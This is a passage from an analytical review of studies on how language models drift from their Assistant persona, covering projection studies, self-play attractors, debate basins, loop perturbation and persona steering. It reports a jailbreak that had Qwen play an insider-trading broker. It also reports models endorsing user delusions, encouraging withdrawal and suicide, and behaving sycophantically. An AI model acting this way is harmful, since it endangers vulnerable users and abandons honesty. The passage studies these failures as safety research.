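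In coding and writing conversations, the average projection fell slightly but generally stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it ended much lower. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users, although Gemma also moved away from the Assistant in some writing conversations, and Llama moved furthest in philosophical ones.

Some of the difference between conversation topics was there from the start. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first principal component, projections in therapy-like and philosophical conversations often started low or fell as the conversation went on. Projections in writing conversations sometimes started low and then rose. A low projection on the first reply can't result from accumulated drift, because there are no earlier turns.

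As described earlier, the declining averages fit either drift or switching. A second problem is that each point averages only the conversations that lasted that long. Suppose that 50 conversations stay at 10 throughout and 50 stay at 4, so the mean is 7. If 40 of the high ones end before turn 15, the mean of the rest is 5, and the chart shows a decline although no conversation changed. This effect is probably modest here, because the study collected about 15,000 user messages per model, or 12 to 13 per conversation, so most conversations ran close to full length. Plotting only the conversations that reached turn 15 would remove this effect.

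It is also unclear how far the results apply to real users. People checked the transcripts for naturalness, but the simulated users had instructions to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model, keep the conversation going and avoid pleasantries. The study therefore shows that models can move away from the Assistant without a deliberate attack, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating the study with human users.

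### Does the model's position carry over?

A falling projection could also come from a model that responds to each message afresh while the user's messages change steadily. Anthropic describes the models as steadily drifting, but one of the study's analyses suggests this alternative.

Lu and colleagues encoded every user message with a small embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then used linear regression to predict, from the message alone, the projection of the model's next reply and how much the projection had changed since the previous reply. R², the share of the variance that the regression accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the projection but only 0.10 for the change. They concluded that the projection depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the previous projection.

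This result counts against slow accumulation. If each message pushed the model some distance from wherever it already was, an upsetting message would predict a fall, but the position after the fall would also depend on all the earlier pushes. The message should therefore predict the change well and the position badly, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. The result is also hard to reconcile with lasting switches. A model that had jumped to another persona and stayed there would answer even ordinary messages out of character, so the message would not predict its position well.

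However, user messages depend on the conversation so far, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Late in a conversation that has gone badly, a distressed user writes things that few people would write in an opening message, partly in response to what the model has said. Because the message reflects this history, a regression could predict the model's position from it even if that position had built up over many turns. The messages also come from conversations on four very different subjects, so some of the predictive power may come from differences between subjects, such as coding and therapy. A regression on the therapy-like conversations alone would be a stricter test.

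The low R² for the change is weaker evidence than it seems, because random variation between replies can hide a slow drift. Suppose half of all conversations stay level and half drift down by 0.3 a turn for 15 turns, while each reply varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If each message is enough to tell which kind of conversation it belongs to and how far along it is, the messages will account for 70% of the variance in position but only 1% of the variance in the change. A slow drift can therefore produce much the same pattern as a model that responds to each message afresh. The regression is mainly evidence against the possibility that single messages move the model a long way and it then stays there.

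Lu and colleagues don't report a model that predicts the position from both the message and the previous position, which would be an obvious next step. If nothing carries over from earlier turns, adding the previous position should hardly improve the prediction. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because the previous position might only supply information about the message that the embedding lacks. The bland-question test described earlier would be easier to interpret, since the latest message would be identical each time.

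Lu and colleagues also grouped the messages by meaning to see which kinds came before the highest and lowest projections. Requests for practical tasks, technical explanations, edits and how-to advice kept the model near the Assistant. The lowest projections followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experiences, disclosed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice. A low projection isn't always a failure, since a model that writes rough, ironic prose at a user's request is doing what an assistant should do.

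### Four single conversations

Tracing single conversations avoids the problem of averaging across them. Lu and colleagues describe four conversations in which a person or a language model played a user whose behaviour might lead to a bad response.

The projection declined gradually in three of the conversations. In one, a user talked to Qwen about AI consciousness and kept rejecting its cautious answers. The model moved from hedging to endorsing the user's belief that they had discovered something important, and kept doing so after the user mentioned that their family was worried. The projection fell as the user pushed back and then stayed low. In another, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and increasingly withdrew from other people. The model offered itself as a permanent companion, supported the withdrawal and missed what may have been a reference to suicide. In the third,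 a user became attached to Llama. The model was careful at first, but it later claimed a special connection and by the end was encouraging the user's apparent wish to die.

These three traces are the study's best evidence of gradual change, because each shows one conversation moving through intermediate values over several turns. But the users' messages also escalated gradually, so a model with no carry-over between turns could have produced the same traces. Lu and colleagues picked these conversations as illustrations, and three examples can't show how common the pattern is.

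The fourth conversation began with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps people trade on inside information, and the projection started far from the Assistant. It then fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for an explanation, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's usual range.

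The trace of this conversation shows that the projection can move a long way in one turn when the prompt requires it, and that it can recover while the jailbreak is still in the conversation. Lu and colleagues say it also shows "an Assistant attractor", but that reads too much into it. An attractor would bring the model back after a disturbance without outside help, and here the ordinary questions alone may have caused the recovery.

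### When half the replies refuse

After the projection recovered, the user asked about getting a fake passport. Lu and colleagues sampled Qwen's reply repeatedly, and it refused in half of the samples, although it had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests. This is close to the test proposed earlier for distinguishing a mixture from a blend.

The result is good evidence that the earlier text was still affecting Qwen's behaviour, even though the projection was back to normal just before the request. When Lu and colleagues asked the three models harmful questions without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. If the broker instruction no longer had any influence, Qwen should have refused in nearly every sample. A normal projection therefore doesn't show that a model has fully returned to the Assistant.

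It is less clear that the result shows a mixture of two characters. Half of the replies may have come from the Assistant and half from the broker, as the role-play view would predict. But a single character, partly Assistant and partly broker, might also refuse half the time. Almost any intermediate state would divide the samples into two groups, because a reply to this kind of request is usually either help or a refusal.

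Comparing the replies could distinguish a mixture from a blend. In a mixture, the refusals should sound like the Assistant and have high projections, while the other replies should sound like the broker and have low ones. In a blend, both kinds of reply should have similar projections and a similar voice. Lu and colleagues report the share of refusals but not the projection of each sample. Qwen's weights are public, so anyone could repeat the experiment and check.

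### What changes inside the model

A projection shows how far a model has moved from the Assistant but not which parts of the persona have changed. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for those parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Features often correspond to a recognisable concept or style.

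Danilov and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, as it answered as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy) or wrote a story. The 42,500 samples covered 25 emotions because the researchers assumed that emotional exchanges would bring out the differences between characters. They removed features that were too rare, too general or tied to the wording of the prompt, which left between 108 and 225 at each of three layers. They then steered the model with each remaining feature to see its effect.

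They found that the role-play characters kept many of the Assistant's traits. Features that produce typical Assistant traits, such as offering help or reassurance, were active on average in 82% of the Assistant samples and 57% of the role-play samples, but in almost none of the stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four characters, including the dog. So when a user asks this model to play someone, the model seems to add a character to the Assistant rather than replace the Assistant. This makes blends of the two more plausible, because traits of both can be active in the same reply.

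Other features behaved more like a switch. Danilov and colleagues identified two that help determine whether the model speaks as a character, which they call "Immersive Simulation Mode", or stands back and describes one. One of these features was active in 8% of ordinary Assistant samples, at least 90% of samples for each role-play character and all of the stories that users requested. The Assistant and the role-play characters differed mainly in how often the feature was active, since its average strength when active was about the same for both.

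But the autoencoders used in the study may make this look more abrupt than it is. They set a feature to zero whenever its underlying value is below a threshold, so a feature whose value rises smoothly would appear to turn on suddenly. Researchers could check this by measuring the projection onto the same direction without the threshold. The second feature was also less clear-cut. It was active in 45% of samples for the English teacher, whose style was closest to the Assistant's, and in nearly all samples for the other three characters.

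The mode sometimes became active when nobody had asked for role-play or a story, most often when users expressed strong emotions. The second feature was active in up to 23% of samples with stress and 16% of those with anger. In some of these samples, the Assistant became theatrical or wrote stage directions. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that emotional disclosures move models away from the Assistant.

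Danilov and colleagues also found a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B. They then ran a small pilot of ten-turn conversations with Gemma and Llama, in which another model played the user, starting from 12 emotional and 12 neutral messages. In the neutral conversations, both features stayed close to zero. In the emotional ones, Gemma's feature was strongly active from the first turn and averaged 72% of its role-play level. Llama's started at zero, reached its role-play level by the fourth turn and then levelled off.

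Neither result settles the question, although Gemma's looks like a switch and Llama's like drift. Danilov and colleagues chose the emotional messages largely because they had already activated the mode in Gemma, so Gemma's immediate response isn't surprising. Llama's curve doesn't have this problem, but it averages 12 conversations, so sudden jumps at different turns could look like a gradual rise. Either way, Llama's result does suggest carry-over from earlier turns. The simulated user was instructed to keep the emotional tone of the opening message, yet the feature was inactive at first and fully active three turns later. The messages could still have become more intense in response to Llama's replies, so replaying them with some of the earlier turns removed would be a useful check.

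The feature also didn't determine what Llama said. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical. Danilov and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms, perhaps including those behind refusals, can override or mask the mode.

They regard the mode as related to movement along the Assistant Axis. As evidence, they built a similar direction from the difference between Gemma's role-play and Assistant activations, and found that steering with the two features moved the model along it. But they did not track the projection and the features through the same conversations. The projection might fall gradually while a feature activates suddenly at a particular turn, so a departure could involve both drift and a switch.

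### Reasoning models and larger models

The three models that Lu and colleagues studied are all dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. None of them reasoned before answering, although Qwen 3 can when that mode is turned on. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and many write out their reasoning before they reply. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the conversation study on either kind of model, or on any frontier model.

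The closest studies don't fill this gap. Yoo and colleagues used the same three models and didn't follow conversations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examined the activations of 1,000 personas in Qwen3-235B, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, but it measured how many directions distinguish the personas before and after fine-tuning, not how the model moves between them. *ContextEcho* covers 23 frontier models and found strong and weak departures among both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but it examined only their outputs.

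Reasoning could change the result in either direction. A model that begins each turn by working out what the user needs may return to the Assistant's role by doing so. It might also adopt another character in its reasoning, and its visible reply would then be out of character from the first word. Only developers can measure the activations of closed models, but outside researchers could repeat the study on large open-weight reasoning models. The main obstacle is computing power, which Lu and colleagues say already limited the size of the models they used.

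## Tests for attractors in self-play, perturbed loops and successive turns

In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the user's messages kept changing, so it is hard to tell where the model would have gone without them. Some researchers therefore remove the user and either connect two copies of a model, which is called self-play, or repeatedly feed a model its own output. They are looking for attractors, which are states that conversations reach from many starting points and return to after small disturbances. Most of these studies test whether conversations reach such a state, but few also disturb the conversations to see whether they return to it.

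### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known candidate for an attractor comes from Claude Opus 4. In the model's system card (a developer's report on its tests), published in May 2025, Anthropic describes connecting two instances with little more than a prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages that represented silence.

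Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* applies the 90% figure to the whole progression, but the card gives that figure only for the talk of consciousness and uses "most" for the final stage.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each, and found a shared theme more consistently than a shared end state. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The most widespread emoji appeared in only 65.5% of the conversations. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

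These conversations all began with similar open-ended prompts, so they are weak evidence about whether the model reaches the same state from different starting points. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence, because they gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of those conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, the model began by listing darknet nodes and ways to launder cryptocurrency, then praised the "profound beauty" of understanding the system, and finished with short lines about a gateless gate. Anthropic had seen no other state like it. But the card describes no attempt to interrupt a blissful conversation and see whether it would return to that state.

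The stages look more like drift than a switch, but the card only describes them and gives excerpts. It doesn't measure how far each conversation had moved at each turn, so a conversation could have slid gradually from philosophy into gratitude or changed abruptly between two messages. The blogger Scott Alexander, as summarised by Ko and Geiping, has suggested a mechanism for drift in which each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. These small increases compound, as in the self-reinforcing loop of the toy model described earlier.

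The bliss state may also depend on forcing the conversation to continue, since two polite assistants that must keep replying after they run out of things to say have little left to write except more thanks. When Anthropic let the models end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence.

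Later Claude models fit this explanation. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports 200 self-play conversations for each of several models. Conversations ended in the bliss state 32% of the time for Claude Opus 4.1, and never for models from the 4.5 generation onward. They shrank to exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. In one example, the two copies wrote a sonnet together and then said goodbye repeatedly.

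The topics also differed between models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience. The end state therefore depends on training, and a developer can remove one end state without removing the tendency to become repetitive. Anthropic says it is unclear whether these differences amount to personalities or are only trained habits of style.

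### Where debating models end up

In a June 2026 paper, Ko and Geiping compared models from several companies. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired different models.

To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic so that vocabulary alone would not make debates on different subjects look different. They treated the last reply of each debate as its endpoint. In self-play, each model's endpoints occupied a region of their own, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor-like basin.

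Ko and Geiping support this with a basin separation score. For each model, they find the other model whose endpoints are nearest and average the squared distances between all pairs of endpoints, one from each model. They divide the result by the average squared distance between the first model's endpoints and their own centre. They take any score above 1 as a sign that the model's endpoints are separate from those of the nearest model. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano to 4.08 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

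But the formula gives a score above 1 even for models whose endpoints overlap completely. Suppose two models both have endpoints at 0 and 2 on a line. The centre is 1, and each endpoint's squared distance from it is 1. The four squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the score is 2 although the sets are identical. Four of the eight models that Ko and Geiping scored were below 2. A score below 2 means that the neighbour's endpoints are more tightly packed than the model's own, not that the two sets overlap. The score is informative about separation only when it is well above 2, as it is for Gemini.

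Two checks by Ko and Geiping are more convincing. They replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral "discussants", and the models still ended in separate regions. They also ran some of the debates three times with different random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar places. The results suggest that the endpoint depends more on the model than on its instructions or chance. However, neither check tested what happens when a conversation that has already settled is disturbed.

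The debates began close together and moved apart progressively, which fits a gradual approach to an attractor. But the plotted paths are averages over topics, so they could hide sudden changes in individual debates.

The distances also come from embeddings of the visible text, not from the debating models' activations. An embedding can change because a reply has become more flattering or more formal, even if the model is still acting as the Assistant. When a judge model rated the replies for eight traits, Nemotron stood out for intensity and agreement, xAI's Grok 4.1 for negativity and rebuttal, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for commentary on the conversation itself. A helpful assistant could have any of these habits, so the different regions Ko and Geiping found may all fall within the Assistant persona.

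The result for Haiku does match Anthropic's self-play study, in which half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. One study used debates about public policy, and the other gave the models no task. Because Haiku showed the same behavior from such different starting points, the two studies together are better evidence of an attractor than either is alone.

### How paired models pull on each other

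When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than the same models' self-play endpoints. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano converged the most, at 68%, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in self-play.

Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner. They drew a line from the model's self-play endpoint to the partner's and calculated how far along it the model ended. A value of 0 means the model ended at its own self-play endpoint, and 1 means it reached its partner's. On average, Claude Haiku moved least (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano moved most (0.67). Models paired with Haiku also commented more on the conversation than they did in self-play.

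Some of this apparent pull would occur even if partners had no influence. If a model's self-play debate ended unusually far from the partner's, a second debate would probably end closer to the partner's by chance, and the calculation would count the difference as movement towards the partner. Models whose endpoints vary more from run to run would therefore seem more easily influenced. The 23.6% figure doesn't have this bias, because it compares the distance between two endpoints with the distance between two others. Haiku's commentary also spread to its partners, which is independent evidence that the influence is real.

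The models also moved sideways, by 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints, so mixing two models didn't simply produce a blend of their usual end states. Where a conversation settles depends partly on the partner, and human users have different habits from models, so an attractor found in self-play may not exist in ordinary use.

### How much text it takes to move a settled loop

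To test whether a state is stable, researchers have to disturb it. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this with GPT-4o mini. In the main experiment, the model continued a piece of text for 30 steps, with each new passage added to what it would read next. Kaplanski turned the recent text at each step into an embedding and sorted the embeddings into clusters. A loop could then count as attractor-like if it met at least three of four criteria:

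1. A simple classifier can predict the final cluster from the state just before the end at least 70% of the time.
2. The loop revisits earlier positions, or stays in one cluster, clearly more than a comparison loop does, for example one with its steps shuffled.
3. At least two of three embedding models agree on whether the loop revisits earlier positions often, sometimes or rarely.
4. Runs from the same start draw closer together, alternate between two states, collapse to nearly constant text, or come back after leaving.

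The criteria describe undisturbed loops. Kaplanski then inserted extra text partway through a run and compared the result with an undisturbed run that had started from the same text. The most effective insertions were passages from the late steps of other runs, which looked as if they belonged in the loop. About 40 tokens, or two sentences, were enough for half of the disturbed runs to end in a different cluster from the matching undisturbed runs.

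That number overstates how fragile the loops are. Two undisturbed twins already ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because the model samples its tokens at random. As the insertions grew to 400 tokens, the share of runs that differed from their twins levelled off at about 67%, so the insertions added at most 32 percentage points. Off-topic paragraphs had no clear effect on this loop, so the content of the inserted text mattered as well as its length.

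Kaplanski also distinguishes a momentary switch, where the loop changes cluster just after the insertion but later returns, from a lasting escape. The looser definition of a lasting escape requires the loop to jump and end outside its original cluster, while the stricter one requires it to end in the cluster it jumped to.

How often an escape lasted depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36% of runs escaped under the looser definition after a 400-token insertion, and about 16% under the stricter one. When the loop kept everything, about half escaped under the looser definition at 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500 tokens. Under the stricter definition, the rate reached 50% only at about 1,500 tokens. In the loop with limited memory, the inserted passage dropped out of the text within 10 to 15 steps, after which the model could no longer respond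 to it directly. This fits the earlier argument that whatever persists in a conversation is in the transcript. Kaplanski notes that limited memory has a drawback, because corrections drop out of the text as quickly as bad influences do.

Two features of the method make the changes look more like switches. First, every position is assigned to one cluster, so a small movement across a cluster boundary counts as much as a large one. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement between undisturbed twins. Second, Kaplanski embedded only the last 4,000 characters of the running text, roughly 1,000 tokens. A 1,500-token insertion fills that window, so the finding that 96% of runs jumped immediately after the insertion mostly reflects the inserted text. Kaplanski attributes about half of one puzzling dip in the results to this overlap. Plotting the positions of the model's own replies, without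 clusters, would better show whether the loop moved in one step or several.

GPT-4o mini was continuing essays and stories here, so the clusters are kinds of text, not personas. The method would transfer easily to self-play. A researcher could let a conversation settle into emoji and goodbyes, insert a question about tax forms, and count how many turns pass before the goodbyes return. This would test whether conversations return to the attractors in Anthropic's and Ko and Geiping's studies after being disturbed, which is the half of the evidence still missing.

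### Whether one reply predicts the next

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) looked for persistence in simpler behaviours. It tested whether a model that has just refused a request, made a factual error or deferred to a user's opinion is more likely to do so again. The researchers recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour and treated the conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.

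A chain with two states can be written as a small table, called a transition matrix. With invented numbers, a model's refusals might look like this:

| | Next reply refuses | Next reply answers |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 80% | 20% |
| After an answer | 30% | 70% |

If earlier replies made no difference, the two rows would be identical. Here a refusal makes another refusal much more likely. Simhi and colleagues summarise the matrix by its trace, the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. Identical rows always give a trace of 1, because the chances of refusing and answering must add up to 100%. This matrix has a trace of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

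Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the fraction of the first reply's effect that remains after each turn, here 0.5. One turn after a refusal, the chance of refusing is 80%, compared with 30% after an answer, a gap of 50 percentage points. A turn later the chances are 70% and 45%, and then 65% and 52.5%. The gap halves each time, and both chances approach 60%. A trace above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the model is stuck, since the first reply in this example has little influence after five or six turns.

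Simhi and colleagues tested three open models on six question sets, with 100 conversations for each model and set. The average trace was 1.31. It was highest for refusal, at 1.57 and 1.59 on the two question sets, and lowest for factual errors, at 1.12 and 1.13. For sycophancy, it was 1.33 when the user suggested the right answer and 1.14 when the user suggested a wrong one. On one of the refusal sets, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns.

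However, Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before, to imitate a coherent conversation. Similar questions tend to get similar answers, even from a model that responds only to the latest question. Suppose such a model refuses 90% of one kind of question and 10% of another, the two kinds are equally common, and each conversation contains only one kind. Then 82% of the replies that follow a refusal will also be refusals, and the trace will be 1.64, higher than any average in the study.

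When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the carry-over shrank. They conclude that history has less influence when the topic keeps changing. But much of the apparent carry-over may have come from the similarity of neighboring questions before they were shuffled. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking each question in a new conversation and comparing the reply with the one given after a refusal, since any difference would have to come from the history.

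### The angle between two behaviours

Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence in the activations of the open models. They took the activation at the first token of each answer and averaged it separately for answers with and without the behaviour. A larger angle between the two averages means that the model represents the two kinds of answer more differently. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for factual errors, depending on the model and question set. Behaviours with larger angles tended to have higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

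Simhi and colleagues interpret a large angle as a "geometric trap", because the activation has to turn further before the model's behaviour changes. They also compare this angle with how far the activation turns when a model goes from refusing to answering, or the reverse. If the activation turns by less than the angle, it ends up between the two averages, even though the reply is clearly either a refusal or an answer. The behaviour would then have switched while the activation moved only part of the way.

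But the correlation doesn't show that large angles cause persistence. Refusals often begin with stock phrases such as an apology, so their first tokens differ from those of ordinary answers, whereas right and wrong answers to a trivia question may both begin with somebody's name. These first tokens could explain the difference in angle, and the similar questions could explain the difference in trace. Steering would be a better test. If large angles do cause persistence, the next reply should change more easily after a researcher moves the activation partway from one average to the other.

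### How carry-over fits with the importance of the latest message

These results seem to conflict with the regression by Lu and colleagues, in which the latest user message accounted for more than half of the variance in the model's position on the Assistant Axis. Both can be true, partly because Simhi and colleagues found only modest carry-over. In a two-state chain that has reached equilibrium, the previous reply accounts for (trace − 1)² of the variance. That is 0.31², or about 10%, for their average trace. Even for refusal it is only about a third, which leaves enough for the latest message. Some of the variance attributed to the previous reply may also be due to the latest message, because that message resembled the one before it.

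Carry-over may also matter most when a decision is close. A model that would refuse a request 99% of the time in a new chat will usually refuse it whatever came before, but if the request is borderline, a small influence from earlier turns can change the reply. A regression on the projection could therefore find little carry-over even in conversations where carry-over changes what the model does.

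In an experiment described in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had a user send the model "hi" over and over. For about seven turns, the model was confused and remarked on the pattern. It then settled on a format, such as a serial story or a run of fun facts, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns, until its replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". The user's message was the same each time, so the changes must have come from the rest of the transcript. There was a fairly clear change of behaviour after the first few turns, followed by a long gradual escalation.

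So when the latest message asks for something specific, it may influence the model more than the earlier conversation does. A request for help with a spreadsheet, for example, gives the model a reason to act as the Assistant. The earlier conversation may matter more when the user just writes "go on". Ordinary chats contain both kinds of message.

### Sliding back to the Assistant

Bliss and goodbyes are attractors outside a model's usual role. The Assistant role may be an attractor too, in which case a model given another persona should drift back towards it. Li and colleagues reported an early version of this in 2024. In their study, as Ko and Geiping describe it, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Li and colleagues suggested that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. A 200-token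 persona description makes up half of a 400-token conversation but only 5% of a 4,000-token one, so its influence may fade as the text grows.

Newer models still drift from their assigned personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judge models, which weren't told the student's assigned persona, rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms. Without intervention, the models expressed the persona less as the conversations went on.

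Leins and colleagues tried several ways to reduce drift. A two-sentence reminder of the persona reduced the rate of drift by 22–27%, and repeating the full description reduced it by 35–38%. An instruction written by another model, which named the symptoms that had faded or become exaggerated, reduced it by 87%. None stopped drift completely. Each instruction was visible to the model for only one reply, so the large effect of the specific one is another sign of how much recent text matters.

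The persona doesn't seem to vanish all at once. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models still answered consistently with their persona when asked about it directly, even as its traits faded from their spontaneous conversation. This looks more like a blend than a completed switch to the Assistant. Tests based on direct questions can therefore miss a departure that is obvious in the rest of the conversation.

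It is less certain that the models were returning to the Assistant in particular. A falling symptom score shows that a model is leaving its assigned persona, but not which persona it is moving toward. Leins and colleagues left out the default persona and students with mild symptoms because these had shown negligible drift in earlier work. Negligible drift is what we would expect if the Assistant is an attractor, but it could also occur because a character with few symptoms has few to lose. Yan and colleagues (2024), cited by Leins and colleagues, provide more direct support. They found that models gradually stopped following the constraints users had set and eventually returned to their default way of responding.

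A model can also lose its persona by copying its partner, which Luo and Laban (2026) call "echoing" in *SPASM*. They studied conversations between a client model with an assigned persona and another model that responded to it. They suspected that models were confusing their own lines with their partner's, so they relabelled the transcript for each model to mark which lines were its own. Human checkers then found no echoing, and the clients' answers to questions about their concerns and emotions stayed closer to their original answers. Because the relabelling left the content of the conversation unchanged, at least some of the drift had come from confusion about who was speaking rather than from the pull of a default character.

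In the study of students with ADHD, the friend was a neutral conversation partner, so the symptom score would have fallen whether the model was copying the friend or returning to the Assistant. Giving the friend more severe symptoms than the student would distinguish these explanations. The student's symptoms should still fade if the model is returning to the Assistant, but increase if it is copying the friend.

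The Assistant could be an attractor in some conversations and not in others. Someone asking about homework keeps sending ordinary messages, which a model would naturally answer in its default character. In self-play between two copies of Claude Opus 4, each enthusiastic message prompted another, and the conversation moved away from the Assistant although neither copy had been told to play anyone else.

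## Experiments that push the model step by step

Free-running conversations show where a model ends up, but each turn changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell what made the model leave character. Some researchers instead change one thing in small steps, either adding examples of another persona to the prompt or steering the activations a little harder, and measure the model's response at each step. A model that drifts should change a little at each step, while one that switches should stay nearly constant for many steps and then change almost completely in a single step.

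### How the odds of a persona add up

On the role-play view, the text of a conversation is evidence about who is speaking. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula that takes N, the number of examples of a persona in the prompt, and m, the strength of steering towards that persona.

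The formula uses log-odds. The odds of a persona are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 2 at 88% and −2 at 12%. In the earlier example of the mystic, each strange exchange tripled the odds, which adds about 1.1 to the log-odds each time. The formula can therefore add the effects of separate influences.

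The formula has three terms. The first, b, is the log-odds before any examples or steering. It is negative for a persona the model would rarely adopt unprompted.

The second term is the evidence from the examples. Later examples add less than earlier ones, so this term grows more slowly than in proportion to N. Previous studies had found that each example's contribution shrinks roughly as a power of the number already seen. If the nth example adds A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, then N examples together add about γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

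The third term is the steering. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the persona corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that its log-odds rise in proportion to how far the activation lies along that direction. Adding m times the direction then raises the log-odds by a·m, where a is a constant. Because this shift is the same whatever the prompt contains, they interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief and examples as evidence that updates it. The full formula is:

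log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, converts the result into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

(One intermediate equation in the preprint has the opposite sign, but the final model matches the version here.)

The crossover, N*, is the number of examples at which the persona becomes as likely as everything else combined. The log-odds are then 0, so γN^(1−α) must equal −(a·m + b). Dividing by γ and raising both sides to the power 1/(1−α) gives:

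N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is zero or more, the persona has a probability of at least 50% without any examples.

With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for instance, the log-odds are 2m − 4 + √N. Without steering, the crossover is at 16 examples, where √N = 4. Steering towards the persona with m = 0.5 adds 1 to the log-odds and lowers the crossover to 9 examples, while steering away from it with m = −0.5 raises the crossover to 25. The table shows the probability of the persona in each case.

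| Steering | No examples | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| m = 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| m = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Steering of 0.5 adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the number of examples, but its effect on the probability varies. It raises the probability from 2% to 5% with no examples, and from 50% to 73% with 16. The same steering can therefore be barely noticeable in one conversation and obvious in another that is already close to the crossover.

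### The fit to five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, one for each persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The prompt contained between 0 and 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would, followed by a new question. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the answer ("Yes" or "No") that matched the persona. For half of the statements this was "No", so the model couldn't match the persona just by always answering "Yes". They took the probability directly from the model, without using a judge or pass mark that could make a gradual change look like a jump.

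For each persona, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicted the results at those strengths. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the predicted crossovers had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results, with crossover correlations of 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B.

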